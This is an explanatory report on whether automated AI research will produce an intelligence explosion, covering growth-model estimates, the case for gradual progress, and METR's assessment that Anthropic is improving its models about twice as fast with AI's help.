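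Chan and colleagues calculate a much faster explosion. They use estimates from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025), which average 1.40 for l and 1.01 for b across three fields of AI research. Each doubling would then take about 76% as long as the last. If the first took four and a half months, progress would be ten times faster after about a year and a half. With l = 0.6 and b = 0.5, that speed-up would take about five years. The difference between l and b determines how sharply progress accelerates, while r determines only whether it does.

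An l of 1.40 looks too high. It means that doubling the number of researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast. Economists normally assume that l is at most 1, and *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) does too. Setting l to 1 while keeping r the same would delay the tenfold speed-up from about 17 months to about 23.

Ord also points out that when A measures only efficiency, the equation describes AI researchers becoming more numerous but not more intelligent. He therefore treats the equation as something of a lower bound, since AI could also work on improving its own intelligence.

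### How large r is

Nobody can yet observe r after full automation, so researchers estimate it from the past. It is roughly the number of times software has doubled in efficiency for each doubling of all the research effort so far. Eth and Davidson collected estimates for several fields, most of them from Epoch AI:

| Field | Central estimate of r | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Image recognition | 1.4 | Covers the cost of training models, not of running them |
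| Reinforcement learning | 1.6 | Measures savings in data, not in compute |
| Computer chess | 0.8 | The programs did not use modern neural networks |
| Linear programming (a method of optimisation) | 1.1 | Rarely uses neural networks |
| Solvers for logic puzzles | 3.5 | Rarely use neural networks |
| Algorithms in general | About 4 | Infers research effort from US jobs and degrees |

Eth and Davidson then adjusted for progress that these figures leave out. Counting improvements made after a model's initial training might double r, and so might counting new abilities as well as more efficient versions of old ones. After the adjustments, their best guess for r was 1 to 4. The adjustments are rough judgements, and without them the estimates closest to modern AI are only moderately above 1.

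The underlying data are poor as well. Researchers often measure effort by counting the people who publish papers in a field, which can leave out useful work in neighbouring fields. Compute was also growing rapidly in the years studied, so some of the gains credited to researchers may have come from larger training runs. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that much of the measured gain could come from scaling up a handful of changes that work better in large models. Whitfill and Wu (2025) argue in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* that a high r won't be enough for an explosion if extra researchers can't make up for a shortage of compute.

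Most later estimates are near the bottom of Forethought's original range. Later in 2025, Davidson and a colleague put r at 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. Ho and Whitfill's central estimates were 1.26 for computer vision and 1.89 for language models, the most relevant field. The bottom of their range for language models was slightly above 1.

The newest estimate, from October 2026, is by Tadepalli, a researcher at the institute GovAI. It separates AI's capability, the share of research tasks it can do at all, from its efficiency, the amount of research each unit of compute delivers on those tasks. An explosion requires both to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improved, progress would be limited by how fast people could do the tasks that AI couldn't. If only capability improved, the same chips would have to cover more and more tasks.

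Tadepalli found that efficiency is the more likely obstacle. Efficiency has been growing about 2.5-fold a year and research staff at the leading companies about 2.4-fold, which gives an r of 1.07. Each doubling of research effort therefore makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, just above the twofold gain needed to keep progress from slowing. The equivalent of r for capability is 3.45, which leaves a much larger margin. But that estimate relies on the lengths of 96 tasks in METR's tests, and real AI research may include a larger share of very long tasks.

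Both conditions held in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations. The simulations only reflect how widely the published evidence varies, so 49% is not the probability of an explosion. The outcome depended mostly on how fast efficiency grows. An explosion occurred in 85% of the fifth of simulations with the fastest growth, and in none of the fifth with the slowest. Existing estimates of that growth differ by a factor of ten, so better measurements could greatly change the result.

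Davidson's latest revision, in November 2026, considers methods that help large models more than small ones. A laboratory with a fixed stock of chips couldn't keep making its training runs larger to get more out of such methods, so r would be lower than past data suggest. Davidson concludes that this counts against an explosion, but probably only slightly, because he guesses that companies measure their algorithmic progress every few months, too short a time for larger training runs to distort the result much. Only the companies have the data to check this, and he has asked them to publish it.

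The estimates fit accelerating progress slightly better than slowing progress. They don't rule out either, because the central values are as low as 1.07 and most of the ranges extend well below 1.

### Limits and waiting times

Even if r starts above 1, it must eventually fall. There is a limit to how good a program can get on a fixed set of chips, and at that limit r would be zero because more research could not improve the program. The acceleration would end earlier, as soon as r dropped below 1.

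Eth and Davidson reply that this limit is probably far above the first AI that can replace human researchers. Humans are presumably just the first beings on Earth intelligent enough to do science, not the most intelligent beings possible. They also compare how much computing people and machines need to learn. By a rough estimate, a human brain performs about 10^24 operations between birth and productive adulthood. In early 2025, companies were already training their largest models with close to 10^26, about a hundred times as many. If the estimate for the brain is about right, training methods have a lot of room to improve.

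Even with room to improve, r may not stay above 1, because researchers could use up the easier ideas long before they came near a physical limit. If r starts at 3, it can fall by almost two-thirds before progress stops accelerating, but if it starts at 1.07, a small decline is enough. The sooner companies automate AI research, the more of the easier ideas will be left when they do.

Progress could be fast even without an explosion. Eth and Davidson consider a case in which r is 0.7 and the first doubling after full automation takes a month. Each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, yet software still improves about thirtyfold in the first year. They think this might be similar to today's yearly progress from software and hardware combined, but it would start from AI that was already very capable.

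Ord describes another limit, the time it takes to go around the feedback loop once, which he calls the generation time. Growth can head towards infinity within a finite time only if the generation time shrinks towards zero. Chan and colleagues note that a large training run can now take three months or more, although companies can also keep improving a model after its initial training. If every generation took three months, growth could still be very fast, though it could not become infinite in a finite time. For example, if four models in a row were 2, 4, 8 and 16 times better than their predecessors, AI software would be 1,024 times better after one year.

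## The case for gradual progress

People who expect gradual progress mostly accept that AI will do a growing share of AI research. But they doubt that this will keep speeding up progress, and they expect society to change more slowly than the models do.

Proponents of gradual progress don't claim that AI is unimportant or that progress is about to stop. The Princeton computer scientist Narayanan (2026), who compares AI to the industrial revolution, writes in *What will be left for us to work on?*, "We're not AI skeptics." In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the futurist and novelist Naam (2026) expects AI to improve faster than almost any other technology has. In *Lossy self-improvement*, Lambert (2026) predicted in March 2026 that the leading companies would make rapid progress for at least a year, but argued that self-improvement would not lead to a sudden takeoff.

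### The work that AI can't do

Amdahl's law is a rule from computer science for how much faster a whole job gets when only part of it speeds up. Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and AI makes 80 days of the work instant. The other 20 days remain, so the project goes five times faster. The general formula is:

Overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If AI speeds up 80% of the work on a project and the rest takes as long as before, an AI that works ten times faster than people makes the whole project 3.6 times faster. An AI that works a hundred times faster makes it 4.8 times faster, and the speedup can't exceed 5 times unless AI takes on more of the work.

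Toner and colleagues apply the law to AI research. AI might write the code and run the experiments but still be unable to devise new research programmes or operate data centres. Progress would then continue at a manageable pace, with people closely involved.

The main reply is that the share of work left to people keeps shrinking, which raises the limit on the overall speedup. People who expect rapid progress think that each gain in speed means AI will be able to do some of the remaining tasks sooner. Amdahl's law can't settle whether they are right, because it takes that share as given.

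The disagreement is therefore about the remaining tasks. Some participants in Toner and colleagues' workshop thought that AI was automating tasks that are unusually easy to describe and check. If so, fast progress on them only brings researchers sooner to tasks that AI can't do. Other participants thought that apparent barriers would soon fall. For example, the models of 2025 were bad at using a mouse and keyboard, but they might only have needed better software tools. Toner and colleagues concluded that each side could explain away evidence against it, so new data might not settle the question in advance.

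### The work that automation creates

Amdahl's law assumes a fixed list of tasks, but the list grows in what Toner and colleagues call the "expanding pie" model, because people find that further progress requires new kinds of work that AI can't yet do.

Suppose again that AI instantly does the work that used to take 80 of a project's 100 days. Because experiments are now so quick, the team runs many more of them, and people spend an extra 20 days working out which results to trust. Added to the 20 days of work that AI didn't speed up, this makes the project take 40 days, so it goes two and a half times faster instead of five. The extra experiments may still be worth the time, and Toner and colleagues note that progress could be very rapid in this model. Unlike in an intelligence explosion, people remain central to the research.

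But AI can learn the new work too. Supervising coding agents was a new job for Anthropic's programmers in 2025, and by 2026 the agents were delegating hours of work to other agents. People will remain central only if new kinds of work keep appearing at least as fast as AI learns to do them. Toner and colleagues suggest tracking the tasks that researchers do, since a steady supply of new, hard-to-automate tasks would be evidence for the expanding pie.

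### Automation that fizzles

Progress could also slow after AI has taken over most or all of the research. In this "fizzle", each round of discoveries by automated researchers improves AI too little to make the next round faster. In the growth model, this happens when r is below 1. Steve Newman, one of the workshop's organisers, had earlier argued in *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* that AI might speed up its own development for a while, but that the feedback loop "could easily peter out".

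In July 2026, METR (2026) published a note by two of its researchers on what might cause an acceleration in AI progress to fizzle out. They list shortages of data, of experiments and of the computing power to train and run models, and the possibility that AI's gains are too narrow. They don't find the evidence for any of these overwhelming, so they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

A fizzle could still be fast at first. In Eth and Davidson's example with r at 0.7, software still improves about thirtyfold in the first year after full automation. Governments would have to deal with the effects of that year even if progress slowed afterwards.

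### AI as normal technology

The best-known account of gradual progress is the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, which Narayanan wrote with his Princeton colleague Sayash Kapoor in April 2025. They call AI "normal" because they see it as a tool that people can keep under control and expect it to take decades to transform the economy and society. They consider this the median outcome but give no probabilities. The term allows for large effects, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies.

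Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish several stages between a discovery and its effects. Invention produces new methods, such as language models, and innovation turns those methods into products. Adoption is the decision to use a product, and diffusion is its spread through the economy. Each stage has its own speed limit. For example, a law firm could buy an AI system in a day but take years to change how it trains staff, checks documents and charges clients.

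Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, argue that many limits on AI's power lie outside the AI, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. They also think AI does good or harm when people deploy it, which gives governments and organisations many chances to intervene after a company has built a model.

The outside world could slow the development of AI as well as its use. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra and Narayanan discuss self-driving cars, which need to fail in real conditions so that developers can learn from the failures. This takes time, and people may not want to be test subjects. *Automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence* extends the argument to AI in general. On this view, an AI needs a supply of problems to become good at solving them, and only slow, expensive work in the real world provides that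 supply.

A counterargument is that many of these limits are weakest inside AI companies. Toner and colleagues point out that staff there know their own models well enough to give them suitable tasks, and often use new models before the public can. They also build and test models with AI research in mind, because it is the work they know best. Practice in simulations or automated laboratories could replace some real-world experience, and an AI that learned new tasks from very few examples would need less of it. Narayanan and Kapoor could therefore be right that progress will be gradual in law firms and hospitals, even if AI research accelerates sharply.

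Narayanan's position has become more conditional. In September 2025, he and Kapoor wrote that their reasoning would hold even if AI began to improve itself. In his July 2026 talk, he said the framework was correct unless something like recursive self-improvement broke the pattern. He still thought no laboratory achievement would suddenly put everyone out of work.

### From delegated tasks to an intelligence explosion

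A chart from Anthropic showed AI taking on more of the company's research, and some people read it as a sign of an approaching intelligence explosion. In a September 2026 note on his Substack account, aisnakeoil, Narayanan objected that they were treating six different things as one: delegating tasks, automating tasks, automating a whole process, faster progress, recursive self-improvement and an intelligence explosion.

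A researcher who asks an agent to code an experiment and then corrects the result has delegated the task, but the task is automated only once nobody needs to correct the agent's work. Automating the whole research process would also require AI to choose the experiments and decide what to do with the results. Even then, progress might not speed up if most of the extra experiments produced nothing useful. Progress could also speed up without recursive self-improvement if people still designed each new model. And if AI did improve itself, it might make diminishing gains rather than cause an intelligence explosion.

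The highest level of automation on Anthropic's chart was still 0%. Narayanan expects no sudden change even if AI can do every task that someone can specify, because people would still do the essential but hard-to-define work between those tasks. He welcomes this bottleneck because it helps people stay in control. He thinks a research process that runs without people would be a better target for regulation than the amount of computing power a company uses.

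These distinctions mean that a rising line on a chart isn't enough to infer an explosion. But they don't show that AI will stop at any particular step, and each step makes the next more likely. METR's November estimate is directly relevant to one of these steps, since METR attributed most of the faster progress at Anthropic to help from AI.

### The precedent of software engineering

Narayanan's main evidence that automating tasks changes less than people expect comes from software engineering. In 2025, many people thought output would explode and engineers would become obsolete once AI could write nearly all the code. He says many teams have since reached that point and still need their engineers. They release software somewhat faster, but it's unclear how much users have gained.

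*Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2026) compares software work to a sandwich. People first decide what to build, then someone designs and writes the software, and finally people test it, deliver it and take responsibility for it. AI has compressed the middle layer far more than the outer two. In a study of 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub, AI agents increased lines of code eightfold, but software releases rose by only 30%.

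If writing code was never most of the job, Amdahl's law would predict a small effect on releases. Wladawsky-Berger cites a 2019 study of about 6,000 Microsoft developers, who spent about 15% of a typical day reading or writing code and about the same in meetings. If the reading and writing of code took no time, output would rise by at most 18%. In other studies, coding takes from 9% to 61% of developers' time, which would limit output to between about 1.1 and 2.6 times its current level.

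The outer layers also contain difficult work. To decide what to build, a team has to understand its users, its market and sometimes the law. Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect better AI to reduce this work. When AI can make a decision well, every competitor can make it equally well, so people move on to harder decisions that can still give their company an advantage. This is the expanding pie applied to software. Someone also has to check what the agents produce. In one set of records from volunteers, developers kept only 44% of agent-written code in the versions they saved, though the volunteers may not have been typical.

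Narayanan and Kapoor say that the outer layers resist automation for reasons other than AI's lack of ability. But one reason they give for keeping people responsible is that today's AI is too unreliable for important software, and AI could become more reliable. They reply that society could still choose to keep people accountable through norms and law. Companies competing to automate research might not keep people accountable unless governments required it.

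AI research may also need less of the work in the outer layers. A researcher whose small test model fails usually loses only some time and computing power, while a bank that releases faulty software can lose its customers' money. The researcher also needs less market knowledge to tell whether a change improved the model. The software precedent is therefore a better guide to finished AI products than to the experiments behind them. It is still good evidence against treating the amount of AI-written code as a measure of progress.

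### When more output means less progress

Individual scientists have become more productive, but by most measures science as a whole has advanced more slowly. Narayanan calls this the production-progress paradox. He thinks AI could make it worse because researchers who all use the same few models may end up with similar ideas. A laboratory could then run twice as many experiments while exploring fewer directions.

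Increases in research output are easy to see, but scientific progress often becomes clear only years later. Companies may therefore reward the wrong work. Narayanan suspects it is too early to tell whether this is happening at companies that rely heavily on AI for research. His group has also found that AI agents lack creativity and judgement in open-ended research, but he gives this finding less weight because better models might soon overcome these weaknesses.

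AI companies can measure some research progress by testing whether a change makes training cheaper, rather than by counting papers or lines of code. But these tests are much less useful for showing whether a lab has neglected an unusual idea that would have mattered more in five years.

### Naam's case against runaway self-improvement

Naam accepts that AI already helps to improve AI, but in his September 2026 essay he estimates that this feedback would need to be five to ten times stronger to keep itself going. He expects it to remain too weak even if AI does all the research, because each stage of the work has diminishing returns.

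As a simplified illustration of such an estimate, suppose that each improvement to AI leads to another one-fifth as large. An initial gain of 10% would then bring another 2%, then 0.4%, and so on, for a total of 12.5%. If each gain led to another only a tenth as large, the total would be about 11%. Progress would sustain itself only if each gain produced another at least as large.

In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence*, Naam (2026) cites evidence from OpenAI, where token use per researcher rose 124-fold while each researcher ran only 60% more experiments. If the relationship was steady, each doubling of tokens went with about 7% more experiments. He also cites Anthropic's statement that more powerful AI has been key to maintaining the current pace of progress. If ideas are getting harder to find, some of AI's help may go into preventing a slowdown.

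However, the number of experiments is an imperfect measure. AI could help researchers design better experiments or learn more from each one, and neither would raise the count. Tokens are also a poor measure of useful effort, since agents can use many of them on failed attempts.

Naam's result is far more pessimistic than most estimates of r, which have central values slightly above 1. This is partly because he expects less from extra AI researchers. In the growth model, they count as extra research effort, but Naam argues in his October essay that running many agents at once helps them solve more problems quickly but often adds little to their ability to solve harder ones. He thinks sustained self-improvement will need new concepts, and doubts that even billions of copies of today's models would keep finding them.

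Naam's evidence is a stronger objection to the idea that more copies of today's models would be enough to cause an explosion than to Eth and Davidson's case, because they expect the automated researchers themselves to improve. The strength of the feedback is also hard to measure. The METR researchers, who helped write a similar economic model, "The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement", describe their own estimates as very loose and a first draft. Naam also calls for better data and says he could be wrong, as forecasters who underestimated AI have been before.

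### Since the November measurements

Nearly all these arguments predate METR's assessment of Anthropic on 5 November 2026. In September, Naam wrote that there were no signs of acceleration. METR's estimate that the speed of progress had roughly doubled counts against that claim, but a single increase doesn't show that the feedback can sustain itself. Naam kept to his view in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, published on 21 November, arguing that data from OpenAI and Google show that the real research tasks AI can complete are much shorter than influential forecasts imply.

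Other sceptics questioned the source of the estimate. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, points out that Anthropic commissioned the assessment and removed the evidence that METR had found most useful. Anthropic was also about to sell shares to the public and hoped for a valuation of $1.4 trillion. These are good reasons to ask for the missing data, but they don't show that the estimate is too high. METR itself had warned of substantial uncertainty.

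The estimate is also compatible with gradual progress. The AI Futures Project interprets it to mean that AI alone makes progress 1.7 times faster. By Amdahl's law, AI could produce that speed-up by making 41% of the work instant and leaving the other 59% unchanged. A tenfold speed-up would be much harder to reconcile with a lasting bottleneck, because at most 10% of the work could still proceed at its old pace.

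## How much AI already speeds up AI research

Both sides of this argument now cite METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly with AI's help. METR saw far more of the company's data than outsiders usually do, but the public can check only part of its reasoning. Anthropic also publishes its own figures. Some are much larger, and most measure something other than progress.

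### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) a week later. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a summary by the AI news site Bot Mutiny, reports that the work took about two and a half full-time people eleven weeks and included around fifteen staff interviews.

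Anthropic showed METR the benchmark scores of unreleased models, measurements from the main stages of training, the compute used in each stage, staff numbers and records of AI use. It also shared its own analyses of how much AI was speeding up the work, and forecasts for a future model. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models.

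METR is funded by donations, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). METR took no payment for the work, though Anthropic supplied free tokens that METR used mostly to analyse data. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work.

Including Anthropic's unreleased models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7, a figure Anthropic had published with an earlier model, to about 1.9. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks the newer internal models rule out the possibility that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos Preview, and then went back to its old pace, as one could argue from the public models alone. METR dated each model by when most Anthropic employees could use it, so it could place released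 and unreleased models on one timeline.

### The index behind the estimate

The 1.9 comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of unofficial notes, describes the method, which is called item response theory. It gives every model an ability and every benchmark a difficulty, both on the same scale. In its simplest form the equation is:

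Expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−k × (ability − difficulty)))

The number k sets how sharply scores rise as models improve. A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and a more able model should score higher. Because every benchmark has a place on the scale, the method can compare two models that have taken mostly different tests. The writer Todd guesses in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic's version differs from Epoch AI's mainly by including more coding and agent tasks.

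METR found that Anthropic's scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before it, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, Anthropic has made about as much progress in the past year as it used to make in two.

The interval is narrower than the real uncertainty. It accounts for errors in each model's score, but not for the choice of which models to include or how to build the scale. Test results show that one benchmark is harder than another, but the scale has no natural unit, so how much harder depends partly on what the analyst assumes about the spread of difficulties. When METR varied such choices, the estimate ranged from 1.1, which would mean hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. Most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

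Anthropic's models also score near the maximum on many of the benchmarks. In the equation above, a rise from 98% to 99% counts as much as a rise from 50% to 67%, so a few faulty questions could noticeably shift a strong model's score.

METR got a lower figure, 1.4, when it included models from all developers. One explanation METR considered is that Anthropic's earlier results understated its progress, which would make the later acceleration look larger than it was. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, which would make its own trend the better guide. METR also noted that Anthropic may have had an unusually slow period before late 2025, which would make its later pace look faster by comparison.

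METR based its overall judgement on more than the index. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the old rate, but said they would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times. It is uncertain how far this applies to open-ended work, because the index contains only tasks that someone can grade.

The public evidence for some acceleration is stronger than the public evidence for a doubling. The case for a doubling depends on data that only METR and Anthropic have seen. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected to find much acceleration, so it probably didn't interpret ambiguous evidence to fit a view it already held.

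### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Compute was already growing before October 2025, and the earlier rate of progress reflects that growth, so compute could explain the acceleration only if it had started growing faster. METR had Anthropic's figures for training compute. Without them, outsiders who wondered whether Mythos Preview was simply a much bigger model than its predecessors couldn't settle the question.

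Even when compute is ruled out as the cause, AI progress can speed up without automated researchers, because companies hire more people or one new method speeds everything up. In an April 2026 analysis, Epoch AI found that three of four measures of AI capability had accelerated, and traced this largely to reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer.

METR thinks that causes other than AI probably played a large part in the acceleration in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for most of it, perhaps 80%. METR calls this figure a subjective guess with a lot of uncertainty. In the interviews, one researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now tried far more of them. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on AI's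 share.

If the guess is right, AI accounts for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, so AI alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast. The AI Futures Project took this figure from the assessment. If AI accounted for only half of the extra 0.9, it would make progress about 1.45 times as fast.

AI mostly helps people who still run the research themselves. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model. However, researchers described "signs of life", early hints that it might soon do so.

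### What the public cannot check

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so. METR says it was free to state its main conclusions, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny, the removed material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

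The estimates of algorithmic progress would probably have been the most useful to other researchers. They bear directly on whether better methods are arriving faster, whereas a capability index mixes the effects of methods, data and compute. Readers also can't check the basis for METR's finding, highlighted by Lorica, that no obvious bottleneck would prevent further acceleration over the next year. METR published no separate figures for the stages of training, so outsiders can't tell whether AI speeds up every stage or mainly a few.

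Anthropic's stated reason for the redactions was that the information could help other developers go faster. This is plausible, since a detailed account of what speeds up AI research would be useful to anyone trying to do the same. METR reported the reason without endorsing it, and warned that its criticism of redactions might affect its future access to companies. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, and wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

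Full publication might not have settled the matter. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about them. But publication would have let other people argue for a different interpretation.

Anthropic also dropped one planned part of the assessment midway, before METR had reached any conclusion on it. In that part, METR was going to check how the company divided its compute between making models more capable and making them safe. Anthropic had published its own figures on compute use for one week in July, but METR has not checked them.

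### METR's reviews of two risk reports

In the spring, METR had already examined Anthropic's claims about automated research. Anthropic argued in its February 2026 risk report that Claude Opus 4.6 and the company's weaker models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. By then, its models had become too capable for most of its tests of how well they work alone, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, who judged whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools.

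METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* lists several faults in that survey. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so an employee who put the chance at 1% had to give the same answer as one who put it at 45%. Anthropic told staff in the survey's title and introduction that it would use the survey to decide whether a risk threshold applied. Five people at first gave higher answers. Anthropic contacted them individually, and then wrote that no participant believed the model met the threshold. One of the five had never directly answered the question, and METR objected to Anthropic counting this person as a "no".

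METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It had found Opus 4.6 incapable of such work in its own tests, and after months of public use there were no credible reports of the model automating a field of research. If METR had relied on the report alone, it would probably have disagreed.

It also thought Anthropic's question was too narrow. AI could dramatically speed up progress without replacing researchers entirely, for example by writing all the code and running and analysing all the experiments while people only chose the direction.

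By August, Anthropic was addressing that wider question. It wrote in its public risk report that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but the company also considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the report's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

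METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agrees that the risk of catastrophe was low, this time for the models that existed on 15 July. But METR thinks those models may have crossed the early-warning threshold in Anthropic's safety policy.

METR accepted Anthropic's main conclusion both times, but its complaint changed. In February, it objected that Anthropic had made a confident statement based on thin evidence. By August, Anthropic had much better evidence, and METR's complaint was that the public had been given a more reassuring version of it. In the spring, METR had recommended that Anthropic report leading indicators such as algorithmic efficiency over time. By the autumn, METR could see such estimates but could not publish them.

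### Anthropic's own measures

Anthropic published the first three of these figures in *When AI builds itself*. The fourth accompanies Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026.

| Measure | Result | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Share of newly merged code written by Claude | Over 80% in May 2026 | Low single digits before February 2025 |
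| Code merged per engineer per day | 8 times as much in the second quarter of 2026 | 2024 |
| Researchers' estimates of their own output | 4 times as much in March 2026 | Working without AI |
| Share of AI R&D led by Claude | 26% in August 2026 | Under 1% in February 2026 |

The share of code written by AI is the easiest of these measures to misread. Suppose a team writes 100 lines a day by hand, and AI then adds 900 lines of extra tests and one-off tools. AI now writes 90% of the code and the team produces ten times as much, but the original work goes no faster. Redwood Research guessed that even with AI writing 90% of the code, engineers would be less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to generate a lot of code of very low value.

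Counting code per engineer has the same weakness. Anthropic says its eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. It also says it doesn't reward staff for lines of code, so they have one less reason to pad the total. The quality of Claude's code seems to have improved too. Many Anthropic staff thought it was worse than human code in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026.

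Some of the additional code is useful work that nobody would have done by hand. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same work. Anthropic gained the fixes, but it didn't save four years of work, because it would never have had a person make them.

The share of research that Claude leads is a more direct measure of automation. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that Claude leads 26% of Anthropic's internal AI research and development. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its work records, internal messages and documents for July 2026, and sorted them into a tree of 542 categories. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated it on Epoch AI's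 scale from 0 to 5. At level 4, which Anthropic calls AI leading, the AI does most of a task from a general instruction and people only supervise. In more than 90% of the work, AI at least shared the task with people.

The jump from under 1% to 26% in six months may partly reflect where the line for level 4 falls, rather than a sudden change in what Claude can do. If many tasks were just short of level 4 in February, a modest improvement could have raised the share this much. The ratings also depend on Claude's judgement at two stages, so a mistake that both copies make could go undetected. And deciding the direction of the next model might count as only one task among hundreds, so the last few per cent of tasks to reach level 4 could matter more than the first 26%.

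Anthropic's progress began to speed up around October 2025, but according to the index, Claude still led almost none of the research in February 2026. The early acceleration must have come from AI assisting people or from something else, which fits METR's view that other causes mattered more in late 2025.

Even in August, the tasks that Claude led probably couldn't account for the whole speed-up. If they used to take 26% of researchers' time and now took none, Amdahl's law gives a speed-up of only 1.35. METR's guess implies 1.7, so some of the speed-up must come from the much larger share of work that Claude and people do together. Progress could therefore accelerate a good deal more before AI leads most of the research, and the share it leads may be a late indicator of that acceleration.

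Anthropic has also tried to measure Claude's research judgement. It found 129 moments in real working sessions when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed Claude only the work up to that point, and asked what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which knew how the session had ended, judged whether Claude's suggestion was better than the researcher's. Anthropic's best model in November 2025 beat the researcher 51% of the time, and its best in April 2026 did so 64% of the time. The test used only moments when the researcher had gone wrong, so the 64% result doesn't mean that Claude has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers. The improvement between models is more useful, although with 129 cases chance could explain several of the 13 percentage points.

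### Why people misjudge their own speed-up

Anthropic's March poll asked staff about their output on the kinds of projects they would have been working on anyway, which should exclude extra work like the 800 fixes. By October the reported gains were much larger. In informal emoji polls on the company's messaging system, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Even accurate answers would describe labour uplift, meaning how much faster staff work, rather than the overall acceleration of AI research.

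Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* doubts that such answers are accurate. It argues that a true fourfold gain would be reason to expect much faster AI progress, so Anthropic should say plainly whether it believes the number. Redwood asked for senior people at the company to give their own estimates, with precise definitions, and for an outside group to question staff. METR's interviews in the autumn partly met the second request.

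The best-known reason for distrusting self-reports is a trial METR ran in early 2025 with experienced open-source developers. METR randomly chose which of their tasks they could use AI for and timed the work. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), even though the developers believed it was making them faster.

We can infer very little from that result about the models of late 2026, and the follow-up study couldn't produce a firm new estimate. METR (2026) had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which affected who took part. Some developers also ran several AI agents at once, so METR could no longer reliably measure how long each task took them. The raw results pointed to a modest speed-up, and METR thought AI was probably helping more than it had a year earlier, but it described its data as only very weak evidence of how much more.

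The trial is still useful as a warning about relying on surveys. METR cited its experience with such trials when it questioned Anthropic's 16-person survey. It especially doubted that staff who had hardly used a model could judge how much it might achieve with better tools.

Even honest answers can mislead, because "faster" has more than one meaning. In a May 2026 survey, METR (2026) asked separately about speed (how much less time tasks take) and value (how much more useful the results are to a person's team). A researcher might use AI to make a chart in ten minutes that would have taken five hours by hand, a thirtyfold gain in speed. But if the researcher would otherwise have skipped the chart, the gain in value may be tiny. Measuring only speed can also understate the benefit of AI when it lets someone take on more important work.

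Trials avoid most of these problems, but they are becoming harder to run as developers grow less willing to work without AI. That makes measures of finished models, such as the capability index, more important despite their faults.

### Evidence from other companies

OpenAI's figures show a similar gap between activity and results. Its researchers' token use has grown far faster than the number of experiments they run. Improvement in the held-out loss of OpenAI's models has sped up much more than METR estimates for Anthropic, but the two are hard to compare because loss covers only the first stage of training, while Anthropic's index covers what finished models can do.

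Bot Mutiny notes that METR and Redwood Research also spent three weeks inside OpenAI, but they were testing how well the company monitored its own AI agents, not how fast its research was going. METR's figure of 1.4 is therefore the closest its assessment comes to an industry-wide estimate. It could be too low for the leading companies if their unreleased models are improving faster than their released ones, as Anthropic's are.

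## Whether a shortage of computing power will limit the speed-up

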